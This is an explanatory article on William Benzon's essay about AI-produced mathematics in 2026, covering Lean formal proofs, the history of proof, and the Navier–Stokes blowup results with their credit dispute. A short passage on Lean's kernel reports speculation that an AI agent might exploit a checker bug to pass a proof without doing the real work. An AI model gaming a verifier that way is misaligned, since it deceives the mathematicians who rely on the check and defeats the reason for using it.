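# William Benzon's essay on AI mathematics as a gift

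## The essay, its author and the terms it uses

"The AI Mathocalypse is a gift, unwrapping it will take time and be difficult" is an essay by William Benzon, an American writer on language, mind and culture. The website 3 Quarks Daily published it on 2 December 2026, after three months in which AI systems had solved a large number of open problems in mathematics, some of them famous. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had named this sudden wave of solutions the "mathocalypse" in October. Benzon considers the results a gift that mathematicians will need a long time and a lot of work to understand.

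Benzon, who is not a mathematician, studied philosophy and then humanities at Johns Hopkins University, and took a doctorate in English at the State University of New York at Buffalo in 1978. He recalls on a biographical page that in his 1972 master's thesis on Coleridge's poem "Kubla Khan" he found a structure like a pair of Russian dolls, each nested three deep, and suspected that a computational process, perhaps nested loops, lay underneath. According to his *Hays Tradition*, he was introduced at Buffalo in the spring of 1974 to the linguist David Hays, who had led the RAND Corporation's research on machine translation in the 1950s and 1960s and coined the term "computational linguistics". Benzon joined Hays's research group that year, and in 1976 published an analysis of a Shakespeare sonnet that used the group's methods for modelling meaning on a computer.

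The two went on writing together into the 1990s, mostly about how thought changes over history. They argued that a major new conceptual tool, such as writing, makes new kinds of thinking possible. In the case of arithmetic, they argued that the scientific and industrial revolutions became possible only after Europeans had fully absorbed the decimal system they took over from the Arabs. That is a very large claim about the effects of a number system, but it shows that Benzon had already been thinking for decades about how slowly people absorb mathematical tools when AI systems began to produce proofs.

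Benzon left academic life in 1985, after a post at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, and has since written books on computer graphics (with Richard Friedhoff) and on music and the brain. He also plays jazz trumpet. In an older author note, Hachette Book Group calls him a cognitive scientist. In a grant application that he later put online, Benzon said he had no intention of writing code and described his career as making poems, music and the like more accessible to investigators with "technical skills I lack". He is in much the same position with the mathematics of 2026, and relies on mathematicians to explain what it means.

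3 Quarks Daily suits that kind of writing. Abbas Raza started the site on 31 July 2004 as a daily selection of links. According to The Wire's *Why the Web Needs 3QuarksDaily* (2016), the first day's links included a Cavafy poem, a *New Scientist* article on contact with extraterrestrials, two obituaries of Francis Crick and a piece about Mike Tyson. The site also publishes original essays for general readers, and Benzon had written for it before, including about artificial intelligence.

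### The course of the essay

Benzon begins with the shock of three events: the September results on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow; the hundreds of mathematics papers that the AI company OpenAI released in October; and the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about prime numbers. He found relief in reading Ngô Bảo Châu, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. He then discusses remarks by another Fields medallist, Terence Tao.

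After Tao's remarks, the essay covers some of the history of mathematical proof. It then contrasts chess, which is bounded and well defined, with language, which is neither. Benzon had already drawn this contrast in *Chess, Language, and AI @3QD* (2026), a February post on his blog New Savanna. He considers mathematics a mixture of the two. The last topic is the self-reference of language, its ability to talk about its own words and sentences, as in "this sentence is short". This summary of what follows Tao's remarks is based on the outline in Benzon's introduction, read together with his earlier articles.

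The essay's eventual turn to self-reference goes back to Benzon's work with Hays, whose group studied "metalingual definition", in which words are defined by other words. Benzon (2024) observed that many words get their meaning directly from the physical world, while others get it from patterns of words, which sometimes include the formal symbols of mathematics or chemistry. "Even number" is a term of the second sort. One can see six apples, but six, like every other even number however large, is even by definition.

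### Conjectures, proofs and language models

That definition is enough to show what mathematicians mean by a conjecture and a proof. Suppose someone notices that 4 + 6 = 10 and 12 + 20 = 32, tries a thousand more pairs of even numbers, and gets an even sum every time. They now have a conjecture, which is a precise mathematical statement that people believe but nobody has yet proved. More examples will not prove it, because there are infinitely many pairs and the next one might fail. A proof is a chain of reasoning that covers all the cases at once, starting from axioms (the basic assumptions of mathematics) or from statements already proved. Once someone proves a conjecture, mathematicians call it a theorem.

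For even numbers the proof is short. A whole number is even if it is twice some whole number. So take any two even numbers and write them as 2a and 2b, where a and b are whole numbers. Then

2a + 2b = 2(a + b)

and the right-hand side is twice the whole number a + b. The sum is therefore even.

This is a human-readable proof, one that a person with the right training can follow and learn from. It uses the rule for taking the 2 outside the brackets, and the fact that adding two whole numbers gives a whole number, without justifying either, but any reader can fill these gaps. In a hundred-page research paper the gaps are far wider, only a few specialists can fill them, and a mistake in one of them can go unnoticed for years.

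In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Hales writes that a person could in theory do the checking by hand, but it takes so many steps that people generally leave it to a computer. The proof must therefore be written in a fully specified language, in which every symbol has exactly one meaning. Formal proofs were in use before the AI results. Hales's list of theorems with formal proofs includes the four-colour theorem, on the colouring of maps, and the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack equal balls, which Hales had proved.

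Lean, the language in which AI systems have written many of their proofs, is both a programming language and a proof checker. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) calls it the most popular of several such languages among mathematicians and says the main reason to use it is Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics that Lean has already checked. An author who needs a standard fact can cite it from the library instead of proving it from the axioms.

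The other technology in the story is the large language model, the kind of AI system behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to solve problems. It can write a mathematical argument in ordinary prose or in Lean. Fluent prose may still contain a false step, which a second model reviewing it may also miss. Lean checks whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results in the system. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls this a far more stringent test than asking another model whether the argument looks convincing.

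The models have also made Lean much easier to use. Translating a research paper into Lean used to be slow, specialised work. Taylor now gives instructions that he says let any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model check their own results. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has promoted Lean for years, published Taylor's piece on his Xena project's blog and added that he would probably not have believed it in 2024.

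### The same proof in Lean

Here is the theorem about even numbers in a form that Lean can check.

```
theorem sum_of_evens (m n : Int)
    (hm : ∃ a : Int, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b : Int, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c : Int, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  refine ⟨a + b, ?_⟩
  calc m + n = 2 * a + 2 * b := by rw [ha, hb]
    _ = 2 * (a + b) := (Int.mul_add 2 a b).symm
```

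The first three lines are the statement. "Int" stands for the integers (the whole numbers, including zero and the negative ones), and the reversed E means "there exists". In words, m and n are integers. The supposition hm is that there is an integer a with m = 2a, and the supposition hn is that there is an integer b with n = 2b. The conclusion is that there is an integer c with m + n = 2c.

The rest is the proof. The two "obtain" lines take the numbers a and b from the suppositions, along with the equations m = 2a and n = 2b, labelled ha and hb. The "refine" line uses a + b as the number c, which leaves one equation to prove. The last two lines prove it in two steps, each with its reason beside it. The first step uses ha and hb to replace m with 2a and n with 2b. The second uses the rule about brackets, which the human version used without stating it. Lean's library already has a proof of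 that rule, named Int.mul_add, and ".symm" reverses the equation so that it can be used from right to left.

If the writer had given a × b as the number c, no reason would have justified the last line. Lean would have returned an error message, because it rejects a proof with even one unjustified step.

### What a passed check guarantees

When Lean accepts the file, the theorem in the first three lines follows from the axioms, provided that the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a false proof. This depends only on a small part of Lean called the kernel, which checks every proof. The kernel is small but can still have faults. Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, reports in *Riemann con leche* that people had found very few serious faults in Lean over many years, but that there was a short spike in 2026 because AI models had become very good at finding bugs. Some people began to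 wonder whether an AI agent might exploit such a bug to avoid the work of a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless asked to.

The remedy is to run the same proof through several checkers that different people wrote, because a bug in one will probably be absent from the others. Breitner counted 36 checkers in a public collection in early December. He had also built a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. This guarantee assumes ordinary set theory, as mathematicians routinely do. A fault in the checker is no longer a serious worry for a proof that has been checked this way.

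The statement is more often the weak point. Suppose the writer of the example above had carelessly allowed a, b and c to be fractions. Every integer is twice some fraction (7 is twice 7/2), so every integer would count as "even". The proof would work almost unchanged and Lean would accept it, but the theorem would have nothing to do with even numbers. Such a mistake is easy to spot in three lines but much harder to spot in a statement that depends on dozens of technical definitions, and finding it takes a person who knows what the problem was supposed to be.

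Buzzard turned these worries into four questions in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog. Torres (2026) lists them in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles (Lean can process it without errors), whether it proves the theorem in question, and whether it relies on a bug in the kernel. On the third question, Buzzard found that for around 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem, in a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mastodon. One of those papers has a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a lesser result, the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said otherwise, but a reader who saw only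 that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that the code proved the conjecture.

A proof can pass on all four questions without showing anyone why the theorem is true. In the even-number example, the reason is easy to see because the 2 factors out. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, however, is about 17 million lines of Lean, with no human-readable paper. Torres notes that the checks on it establish that the code proves the statement but do not explain the proof. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof one day after its release, and added that they looked forward to the work that would "help explain the new ideas in this proof". Benzon calls this work unwrapping, which means understanding a result well enough to explain it, simplify it and use its ideas elsewhere.

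## What proofs were for before 2026

Benzon's essay covers some of the history of mathematical proof, which philosophers and mathematicians have told at greater length. For most of that history, whoever found a proof also understood it, and so did anyone who checked it carefully, so mathematicians had little reason to ask whether they wanted proofs for certainty or for understanding.

### From Greek geometry to formal logic

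The philosopher Howard Stein, in *Logos, Logic, and Logistike*, places the birth of mathematics in Greece between the sixth and fourth centuries BC. The Babylonians had much mathematical knowledge many centuries earlier, but Stein reserves the word for a discipline with clear definitions and rigorously proved theorems. For example, a Babylonian clay tablet gives the square root of 2 to within a millionth, but the Greeks proved that no fraction equals it exactly, which calculation alone could not have shown.

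The proof, to which Aristotle alludes, needs little more than even numbers. Suppose that p/q is a fraction in lowest terms whose square is 2. Then

p² = 2q²

so p² is even, and p must be even too, because the square of an odd number is odd. Write p as 2r. Then 4r² = 2q², which gives q² = 2r², so q is even as well. But a fraction with an even top and an even bottom is not in lowest terms, so there is no such fraction. Around 300 BC Euclid's *Elements* arranged hundreds of theorems so that each followed from earlier ones and from a few starting assumptions, and it remained the model of a proof for two thousand years.

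*The Future of Mathematics* (Avigad 2026) opens by quoting Stein, who argues that mathematics had a "second birth" in the nineteenth century. Jeremy Avigad, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, published the essay on Terence Tao's blog on 5 October. The change Stein describes was partly one of taste. Hermann Minkowski credited the number theorist Dirichlet with the principle of using "a minimum of blind calculation, a maximum of clear-seeing thoughts". Richard Dedekind wrote in 1877 that a proof should come directly from the basic concepts of a theory, and that a good theory should let mathematicians predict how a calculation will turn out.

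Some of the new proofs left people unsatisfied even though they were correct. In 1837 Dirichlet proved a theorem which implies, for instance, that infinitely many prime numbers end in 7, but his proof gave no way of finding them. According to Stein, Leopold Kronecker considered this a defect and was proud to have repaired it in 1885. David Hilbert later used proofs of the same kind in algebra, and Paul Gordan reportedly called them theology.

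The idea of a fully formal proof dates from the same period. Gottlob Frege wanted proofs with no gaps, in which every step follows one of a few logical rules, and in 1879 he published a symbolic language for writing them. Hilbert saw that proofs written this way are strings of symbols, which mathematicians can study like any other mathematical object. He hoped to prove that the axioms of mathematics never lead to a contradiction. In 1931, Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent system with enough arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor refute. A few years later, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no mechanical procedure can decide for every statement whether it has a proof.

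Checking an existing formal proof is still mechanical, and Lean uses this part of Frege's idea. Such checking was hardly practical before computers. Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell needed more than 300 pages of *Principia Mathematica* to reach 1 + 1 = 2.

### Why hard conjectures became the yardstick

In 1900 Hilbert drew up a list of 23 open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis and the Kepler conjecture, and mathematicians have measured themselves against famous problems ever since. A famous conjecture is a good test because the known methods have already failed on it. If able people have tried for fifty years, whoever solves it has probably found a new way of thinking about the area that others can use. The outcome is also easy to judge, because a proof either settles the conjecture or doesn't, whereas people can keep arguing about the value of a new definition or textbook.

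Even a failed attack could pay off in this way. Fermat's Last Theorem says that the equation xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. In 1847 Gabriel Lamé announced a proof in Paris. He had split xⁿ + yⁿ into factors with the help of complex numbers, and had assumed that these new numbers break down into primes in only one way, as ordinary whole numbers do. Ernst Kummer had already found that they sometimes don't. A simpler number system, which includes the square root of −5, shows the problem:

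6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5)

None of these four factors breaks down any further within the system, so 6 has two different factorisations. To fix this, Kummer introduced "ideal numbers", extra factors from outside the system. With these included, both factorisations split into the same smaller pieces. This let him prove Fermat's statement for many exponents, including every odd prime below 100 except 37, 59 and 67.

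He never got the rest, and Andrew Wiles's proof in the 1990s used very different methods. But Dedekind reworked the ideal numbers into what mathematicians now call ideals, in a theory that Stein considers central to everything that came after. (Fermat cannot take all the credit, since Kummer cared at least as much about another problem, the higher reciprocity laws.)

Mathematicians came to reward solving conjectures far above anything else. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis describes unwritten rules under which definitions earn nothing, exposition counts against its author, and the best jobs go to whoever has proved the hardest theorems. He quotes G. H. Hardy, who called exposition "work for second-rate minds". Mathematicians still applied this standard in July 2026, when Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal for his part in proving the André–Oort conjecture.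 According to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), Tsimerman most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do it.

All this assumed a human solver. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, points out that mathematicians had long used some of their goals as proxies for others. Proving an important theorem seemed to require a well-trained mathematician, so it also served as evidence of training and understanding. Ngô now argues that this measure has failed, but doubts about what a proof shows go back at least to 1976.

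### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem is that four colours are enough to give bordering countries different colours on any flat map. Mathematicians trying to prove it usually started by supposing that some maps need five, then took one of these with as few countries as possible. Four colours are then enough for any map with fewer countries.

Suppose this smallest bad map has a country with only three neighbours. Shrink that country away, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back. Its neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one for it, so the map did not need five. The smallest bad map therefore cannot contain such a country. Mathematicians call an arrangement "reducible" if they can rule it out this way.

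Every map has at least one country with five neighbours or fewer. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published an argument that all of these cases are reducible, which would have finished the proof. His argument for five neighbours was wrong, and Percy Heawood found the error eleven years later.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, replaced the case of five neighbours with nearly two thousand larger arrangements. They showed, mostly by hand, that any smallest bad map would have to contain at least one of these arrangements. They then used about 1,200 hours of computer time to show that each one was reducible.

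The four-colour proof "rocked the mathematical world", in the words of American Scientist's *The Proof Is in the Packing*. Nobody could check the computer's part by hand, and the part that people could in principle check was long and tedious. Some also complained that thousands of separate cases gave no insight into why four colours are enough. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas set out to check the proof, gave up, and made a simpler one with 633 arrangements, which still needed a computer.

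Georges Gonthier removed the doubts about correctness in 2005 with a formal proof in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. His work did not supply the missing insight, but others used its methods. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, says that he took from Gonthier the idea of replacing planar graphs (networks drawn without crossings) with hypermaps, which are easier to handle formally. The formal proof of the odd order theorem, a major result in algebra, also used commands that Gonthier had developed for writing his proof.

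### Thurston on what mathematicians want

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the geometer and Fields medallist William Thurston attributed the quarrel over the four-colour proof to a "continuing desire for human understanding of a proof". He thought it had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was right. He compared the quarrel to people new to computers printing out the first 10,000 primes, then finding that they had no use for the list.

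Thurston therefore asks how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and treats proving theorems as one part of that. His example is the derivative, the basic notion of calculus. One can think of it as the slope of a curve, as a speed, as the best straight-line approximation near a point, or as what one sees under a stronger and stronger microscope. Thurston remembers learning each of these as something new. The differences between these interpretations start to disappear once someone writes precise formal definitions, but a mathematician needs several interpretations to think well.

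He objects to giving credit mainly for theorems. He says proofs depend on ideas that a whole community has worked out, and the community then has to absorb the proofs. Even if one person could prove every theorem a field was heading towards, "they are wasted if nobody else learns them". In 1994 nobody could test this across a whole field.

Thurston had seen something like it on a smaller scale. As a young man he proved a series of theorems about foliations (ways of dividing a space into layers) in papers that few people could follow. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the subject, and graduate students stopped studying it. Thurston thought there were still interesting questions to answer, and he blamed the exodus on the difficulty of his papers and the feeling that there was no credit left for anyone else.

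Thurston behaved differently with his next subject, three-dimensional spaces. He had conjectured that all of them break up into pieces with certain standard geometries, and had proved this for a large class. He spent years explaining how he thought instead of hurrying to publish every theorem, and sent notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. The field flourished. Grigori Perelman proved the full conjecture in 2003 by another route, as Thurston had expected somebody would, and *A glimpse into Thurston's work* (2020) describes other conjectures whose solutions depended crucially on his ideas. Thurston's recollections show that many correct theorems in quick succession can cause mathematicians to leave a field, but they cannot prove that explaining made the difference, because they are one man's account of his own career and the two subjects differed in other ways.

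Thurston also had a reputation to defend. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics in a paper that used his work as an example, and *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who quote his essay often forget this. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn agreed that he had found real weaknesses in how mathematicians teach and communicate. But they thought he had avoided their main point, that mathematicians should be honest in published work about what they have proved, and that the written record should eventually contain the proof.

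Thurston thought the effort to write formal proofs was very worthwhile, but that such proofs were "for the present" out of reach and mostly irrelevant. He expected programs that help people compile them to become a standard tool before too many years passed.

### The Kepler conjecture

Johannes Kepler asserted in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the usual pyramid of cannonballs, which fills about 74 per cent of space. The natural way to prove this is to give each ball a share of the space around it and show that the share can never be smaller than it is in the pyramid. The obvious share is all the points closer to that ball's centre than to any other ball's centre. This works for discs in two dimensions but fails in three, because twelve balls around a central one can leave it with a smaller share than it has in the pyramid. A proof has to allow for this tighter arrangement,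 even though it can't be repeated throughout space and so doesn't refute Kepler.

Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson designed a more complicated way of dividing up space, which reduced the problem to the possible arrangements of balls near a single ball. A computer listed every arrangement that might give a counterexample, then eliminated them one by one. The proof, which they announced in 1998, consisted of about 300 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data.

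The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Hales's proof to twelve referees. After more than four years, they reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct but too exhausted to go further. Reports in 2003 said the journal would print a warning that parts of the proof had been impossible to check, but according to MathWorld the published version contains no such note. Hales recalls that the editors instead issued a general policy that they might not check the computer part of a proof line by line.

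Mathematicians were divided about the result. Pierre Deligne, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, said he believed in a proof if he understood it. John Conway told American Scientist that such proofs were "not part of the permanent furniture of mathematics", and expected that someone would one day prove the conjecture without a computer.

Hales was not content with 99 per cent certainty, and in January 2003 he announced that he would produce a formal proof. The project, Flyspeck, finished in 2014 after an estimated 20 work-years, with about half a million lines of code. In *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), Hales, Adams and colleagues report that they corrected hundreds of small errors and one more serious one. They had rewritten the proof so thoroughly that they could not vouch for the 1998 version.

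People learned most from the rewriting. Hales says he asked himself each week whether to improve the mathematics or formalise what he had, and that until near the end improving the mathematics was always the better choice. At one point the text had grown to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. Then in 2007 Christian Marchal found a simpler way of dividing up space, which made the text much shorter but required more computation. *Dense sphere packings* (2015), a review of the book in which Hales set out the new proof, reports that the proof's methods also settled two other conjectures about packings. One is that if every ball touches twelve others, the balls must lie in hexagonal layers.

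### Avigad on problems and understanding

Formal proofs now take far less human work. In a November talk also called *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) noted that Anthropic's Claude had formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The comparison with Flyspeck is rough, because the theorems differ and the 11 days are elapsed time, whereas the Flyspeck figure measures labour. Still, the people who worked on Flyspeck learned a lot by writing the proof, and nobody learns that way when an AI system writes the code.

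Avigad had made a similar point about solving problems in his October essay. He says that when AI does the work, solving the usual kinds of problems no longer goes together with improving anyone's understanding, and he suggests that mathematicians take on harder problems and larger ideas. He also says that all the problems AI had solved so far could be solved by combining techniques already in the literature. But he published the essay one day before OpenAI released hundreds of further results, so his claim covers only earlier results.

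His example of a larger idea is a lecture on the foundations of geometry that Bernhard Riemann prepared to qualify for a teaching post at Göttingen. Riemann proposed a new way of thinking about space without settling any famous conjecture, and Einstein relied on his ideas decades later for general relativity. Avigad doubts that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the success or failure of its attempts, could have recognised the value of Riemann's choices, because the benefits were too diffuse and took too long to appear. The lecture was published in 1868, after Riemann's death. Felix Klein, who was just starting out as a mathematician, remembered that much of it had seemed dark and difficult to his generation, but later mathematicians, who had grown up with the ideas, admired its clarity.

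## September 2026: the Navier–Stokes results

Benzon's essay starts from a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which people use to design aircraft, forecast the weather and study blood flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made a question about these equations one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) quote the institute's reason for asking for a proof: "Because a proof gives not only certitude, but also understanding."

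### The equations and the prize question

The equations describe a fluid by its velocity u at every point and every moment. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, and has the same density everywhere, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f

∇ · u = 0

The first line is Newton's second law, with acceleration on the left and the forces, per unit of mass, on the right. The term ∂u/∂t is how fast the velocity changes at a fixed point. The term (u · ∇)u is the acceleration of fluid due to moving to a place where the velocity is different, as when water in a steady river speeds up as it enters a narrow stretch. On the right, −∇p is the push from high pressure to low, and ν∆u is friction between neighbouring bits of fluid that move at different speeds. The viscosity ν is large for honey and small for water. The last term, f, is any outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The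 second line means that as much fluid flows into any region as flows out of it. Without the friction term, these become the Euler equations, which mathematicians often study alongside them.

Friction evens out differences in speed. The term (u · ∇)u can do the opposite, because the flow carries its own velocity along and can concentrate it in one place. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions always exist in a generalised sense that allows them to be rough. It remained unknown whether a flow that starts out smooth, with no jumps in its velocity or in any of its rates of change, always stays smooth. The alternative is blowup, in which the speed grows without limit in a finite time. Freiberger (2026) phrases the question in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?* as whether physically meaningful solutions always exist.

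Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official statement of the prize problem, which has four versions. Versions A and B require a proof that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, either in infinite space (A) or in a space that repeats periodically (B). Versions C and D require a proof that the flow can break down in those same two settings, and they allow a smooth outside force. Proving any one of the four settles the prize problem, but a proof of C does not settle A, because a fluid might break down only when an outside force acts on it.

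Allowing a force makes blowup much easier to arrange. One can choose any flow, add up the other terms of the equation, and call whatever is left over f, so that the equation holds automatically. But if the flow blows up, f normally does too. To prove C, one needs a flow for which individual terms of the equation become infinite but cancel precisely enough that f stays smooth. To refute A, they must cancel completely, since f must be zero.

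Neither kind of blowup could happen in a real fluid, which is made of molecules and cannot move infinitely fast. The equations would stop describing the fluid.

### Building a blowup in layers

In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the Spanish mathematician Diego Córdoba recalls that ten years ago nobody believed the Navier–Stokes equations could blow up. Opinion began to shift in 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a frictionless fluid in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions. The simulations suggested a blowup at the wall, and Jiajie Chen and Hou later proved it by putting strict limits on the errors in the computation. Computer-assisted work like this became the main approach.

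Córdoba's doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa took another approach, without computers, in his 2021 dissertation. By 2023 he and Córdoba had proved blowup for a version of the Euler equations with a rough external force.

Tao (2026) explains their strategy in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. They start with a smooth flow and add a small, fine ripple to it. If the ripple nearly obeys the equations by itself, given the flow underneath, it needs very little extra force. In a shorter post, Tao (2026) added that the larger flow then stretches the ripple and makes it grow exponentially, until the ripple takes over just before the blowup time. The ripple can then amplify an even finer one, and so on forever.

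The hard part is to keep the total force smooth, because finer ripples have steeper slopes. Suppose the nth layer needs a force of sin(2ⁿx)/8ⁿ. These forces shrink quickly, and their sum is finite. But each derivative multiplies the height of the nth wave by 2ⁿ. After three derivatives, every layer contributes a wave of height 1, so the sum no longer converges. For the total force to be smooth, the layers must shrink fast enough that the sum converges after any number of derivatives, as it would if 2 to the power n² replaced 8ⁿ.

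Late on 7 September 2026, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced blowup under a smooth force for the Euler equations in three dimensions and for two simpler systems, with Lean proofs. They had a great deal of help from AI. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already dealt with one of the simpler systems. Tao thought the method was very likely to extend to Navier–Stokes.

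### OpenAI's announcement

OpenAI announced a solution to the prize problem about twelve hours later. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard a rumour on 1 September that others had solved two Millennium problems, and set a new internal model to work on all the ones still open. The model ran as many agents, which could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. Staff gave versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem to some groups and C and D to others.

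OpenAI also gave the agents some easier problems, and nearly 100 agents found a blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force in about 50 hours. The company then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. Staff used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents reached a proof of version C on 5 September, 88 hours after the start. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write and check the proof in Lean. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars. The company said it did not intend to claim the prize.

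People chose the problems, moved the agents around and decided which ideas to share, but OpenAI credits the mathematical argument to the agents.

### How the vortex blows up

OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves that a fluid of any viscosity, starting at rest, can blow up under a smooth force confined to a bounded region while its total energy stays finite. The paper opens with several pages of physical description that use little advanced mathematics.

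The blowup happens in a vortex. Fluid spirals in towards a vertical axis and spins faster as it gets closer, as skaters do when they pull in their arms. It cannot pile up at the axis, so it flows out upwards and downwards, which makes room for more. Friction carries some of the spin back outwards, but not enough to stop the core from speeding up.

Write τ for the time left before the blowup. Apart from constant factors, the core has

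radius τ^(1/2), height τ^(1/2 − h), top speed τ^(−1/2 − h)

where h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. Kinetic energy is proportional to the speed squared times the volume, so the energy of the core is about

τ^(−1 − 2h) × τ^(3/2 − h) = τ^(1/2 − 3h)

The speed goes to infinity as τ goes to zero, but the energy goes to zero because the core shrinks so fast. If h = 0.005, then when τ has fallen from 1 to a millionth, the core is a thousandth of its original width, its speed has risen more than a thousandfold, and its energy has fallen to about an eight-hundredth. OpenAI compares the lengthening vortex to spaghetti, but by then it is only about 7 per cent more slender than at the start.

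The equation does not balance in a ring around the core, where the vortex joins the calmer fluid outside, and the force needed to balance it becomes infinite. OpenAI solves this by adding short-lived ripples in the ring. A tiny outside force starts each ripple, and the difference in speed between neighbouring layers of fluid makes it grow until friction damps it out.

A ripple moves fluid both inwards and outwards, but it can still carry spin outwards overall. If the outward-moving fluid has a little more spin than average and the inward-moving fluid a little less, both movements contribute. The ripples can therefore supply momentum where the equation lacks it. OpenAI uses two families of them, because both the rotation and the vertical motion need correcting, and makes them finer and finer as the blowup approaches. Together they cancel the infinite part of the force. Further corrections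 deal with what is left, and the remaining force is smooth through the moment of blowup.

As in the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, a larger flow amplifies finer ripples. Their layered method uses these ripples to build up the blowup, but here the collapsing vortex produces the infinite speed and the ripples keep the force under control.

### The dispute over credit

Both sides agree that a rumour about Alpöge and Buckmaster's progress prompted OpenAI's effort. The rumour was exaggerated, since the pair had not solved a Millennium problem. The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI or its model benefited from anything more than the rumour.

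Buckmaster says that after most of a year of slow progress, he and Alpöge found their Euler proof on 15 August and had it checked in Lean a week later. They had used models from several companies and had put their drafts into Codex. On 6 September OpenAI staff told him about a proof of blowup with a force. Live Science quotes him as saying that the word "forced" was "a bright red flag", because almost nobody else he knew of was working that way. Buckmaster says he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions and got no answer. He said he didn't know whether OpenAI had used their data and was not accusing anyone.

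OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before it was public, and says nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. In its announcement, it said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. It added that its proofs differ significantly from the pair's, and that its Euler result is for a fluid with no outside force, while theirs needs one. The company says it contacted the pair to offer a joint announcement, and it recognises their priority for the Euler equations with a force.

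The choice of a forced blowup is weak evidence of copying, because the official problem includes it as versions C and D, and anyone who tried all four versions would have tried those. The method is harder to assess. According to Scientific American, Bubeck said that the model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means from the pair's, but the magazine reported that the Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs. The agents could have found the basic idea in the published papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because they cannot check what was in the training data. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the practical worry of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

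The contribution of two Spanish mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, is less in doubt. Riehl (2026), a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, noticed that OpenAI's paper did not cite them at first and that the company replaced it on the day of release with a version one page longer. The European Mathematical Society (2026) said that the solution followed a strategy closely related to one by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

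### Blowup without an outside force

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. This answers the question that OpenAI's September proof had left open. They again used AI heavily and included a Lean version.

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the strategy as one of the expected ones. It uses a flow that is "discretely self-similar", which means that it keeps repeating itself on a smaller scale. Suppose, for instance, that after each cycle the same pattern returns at half the size. The equations then require it to move twice as fast and to finish the next cycle in a quarter of the time. If the first cycle takes one second, all the infinitely many cycles together take

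1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds

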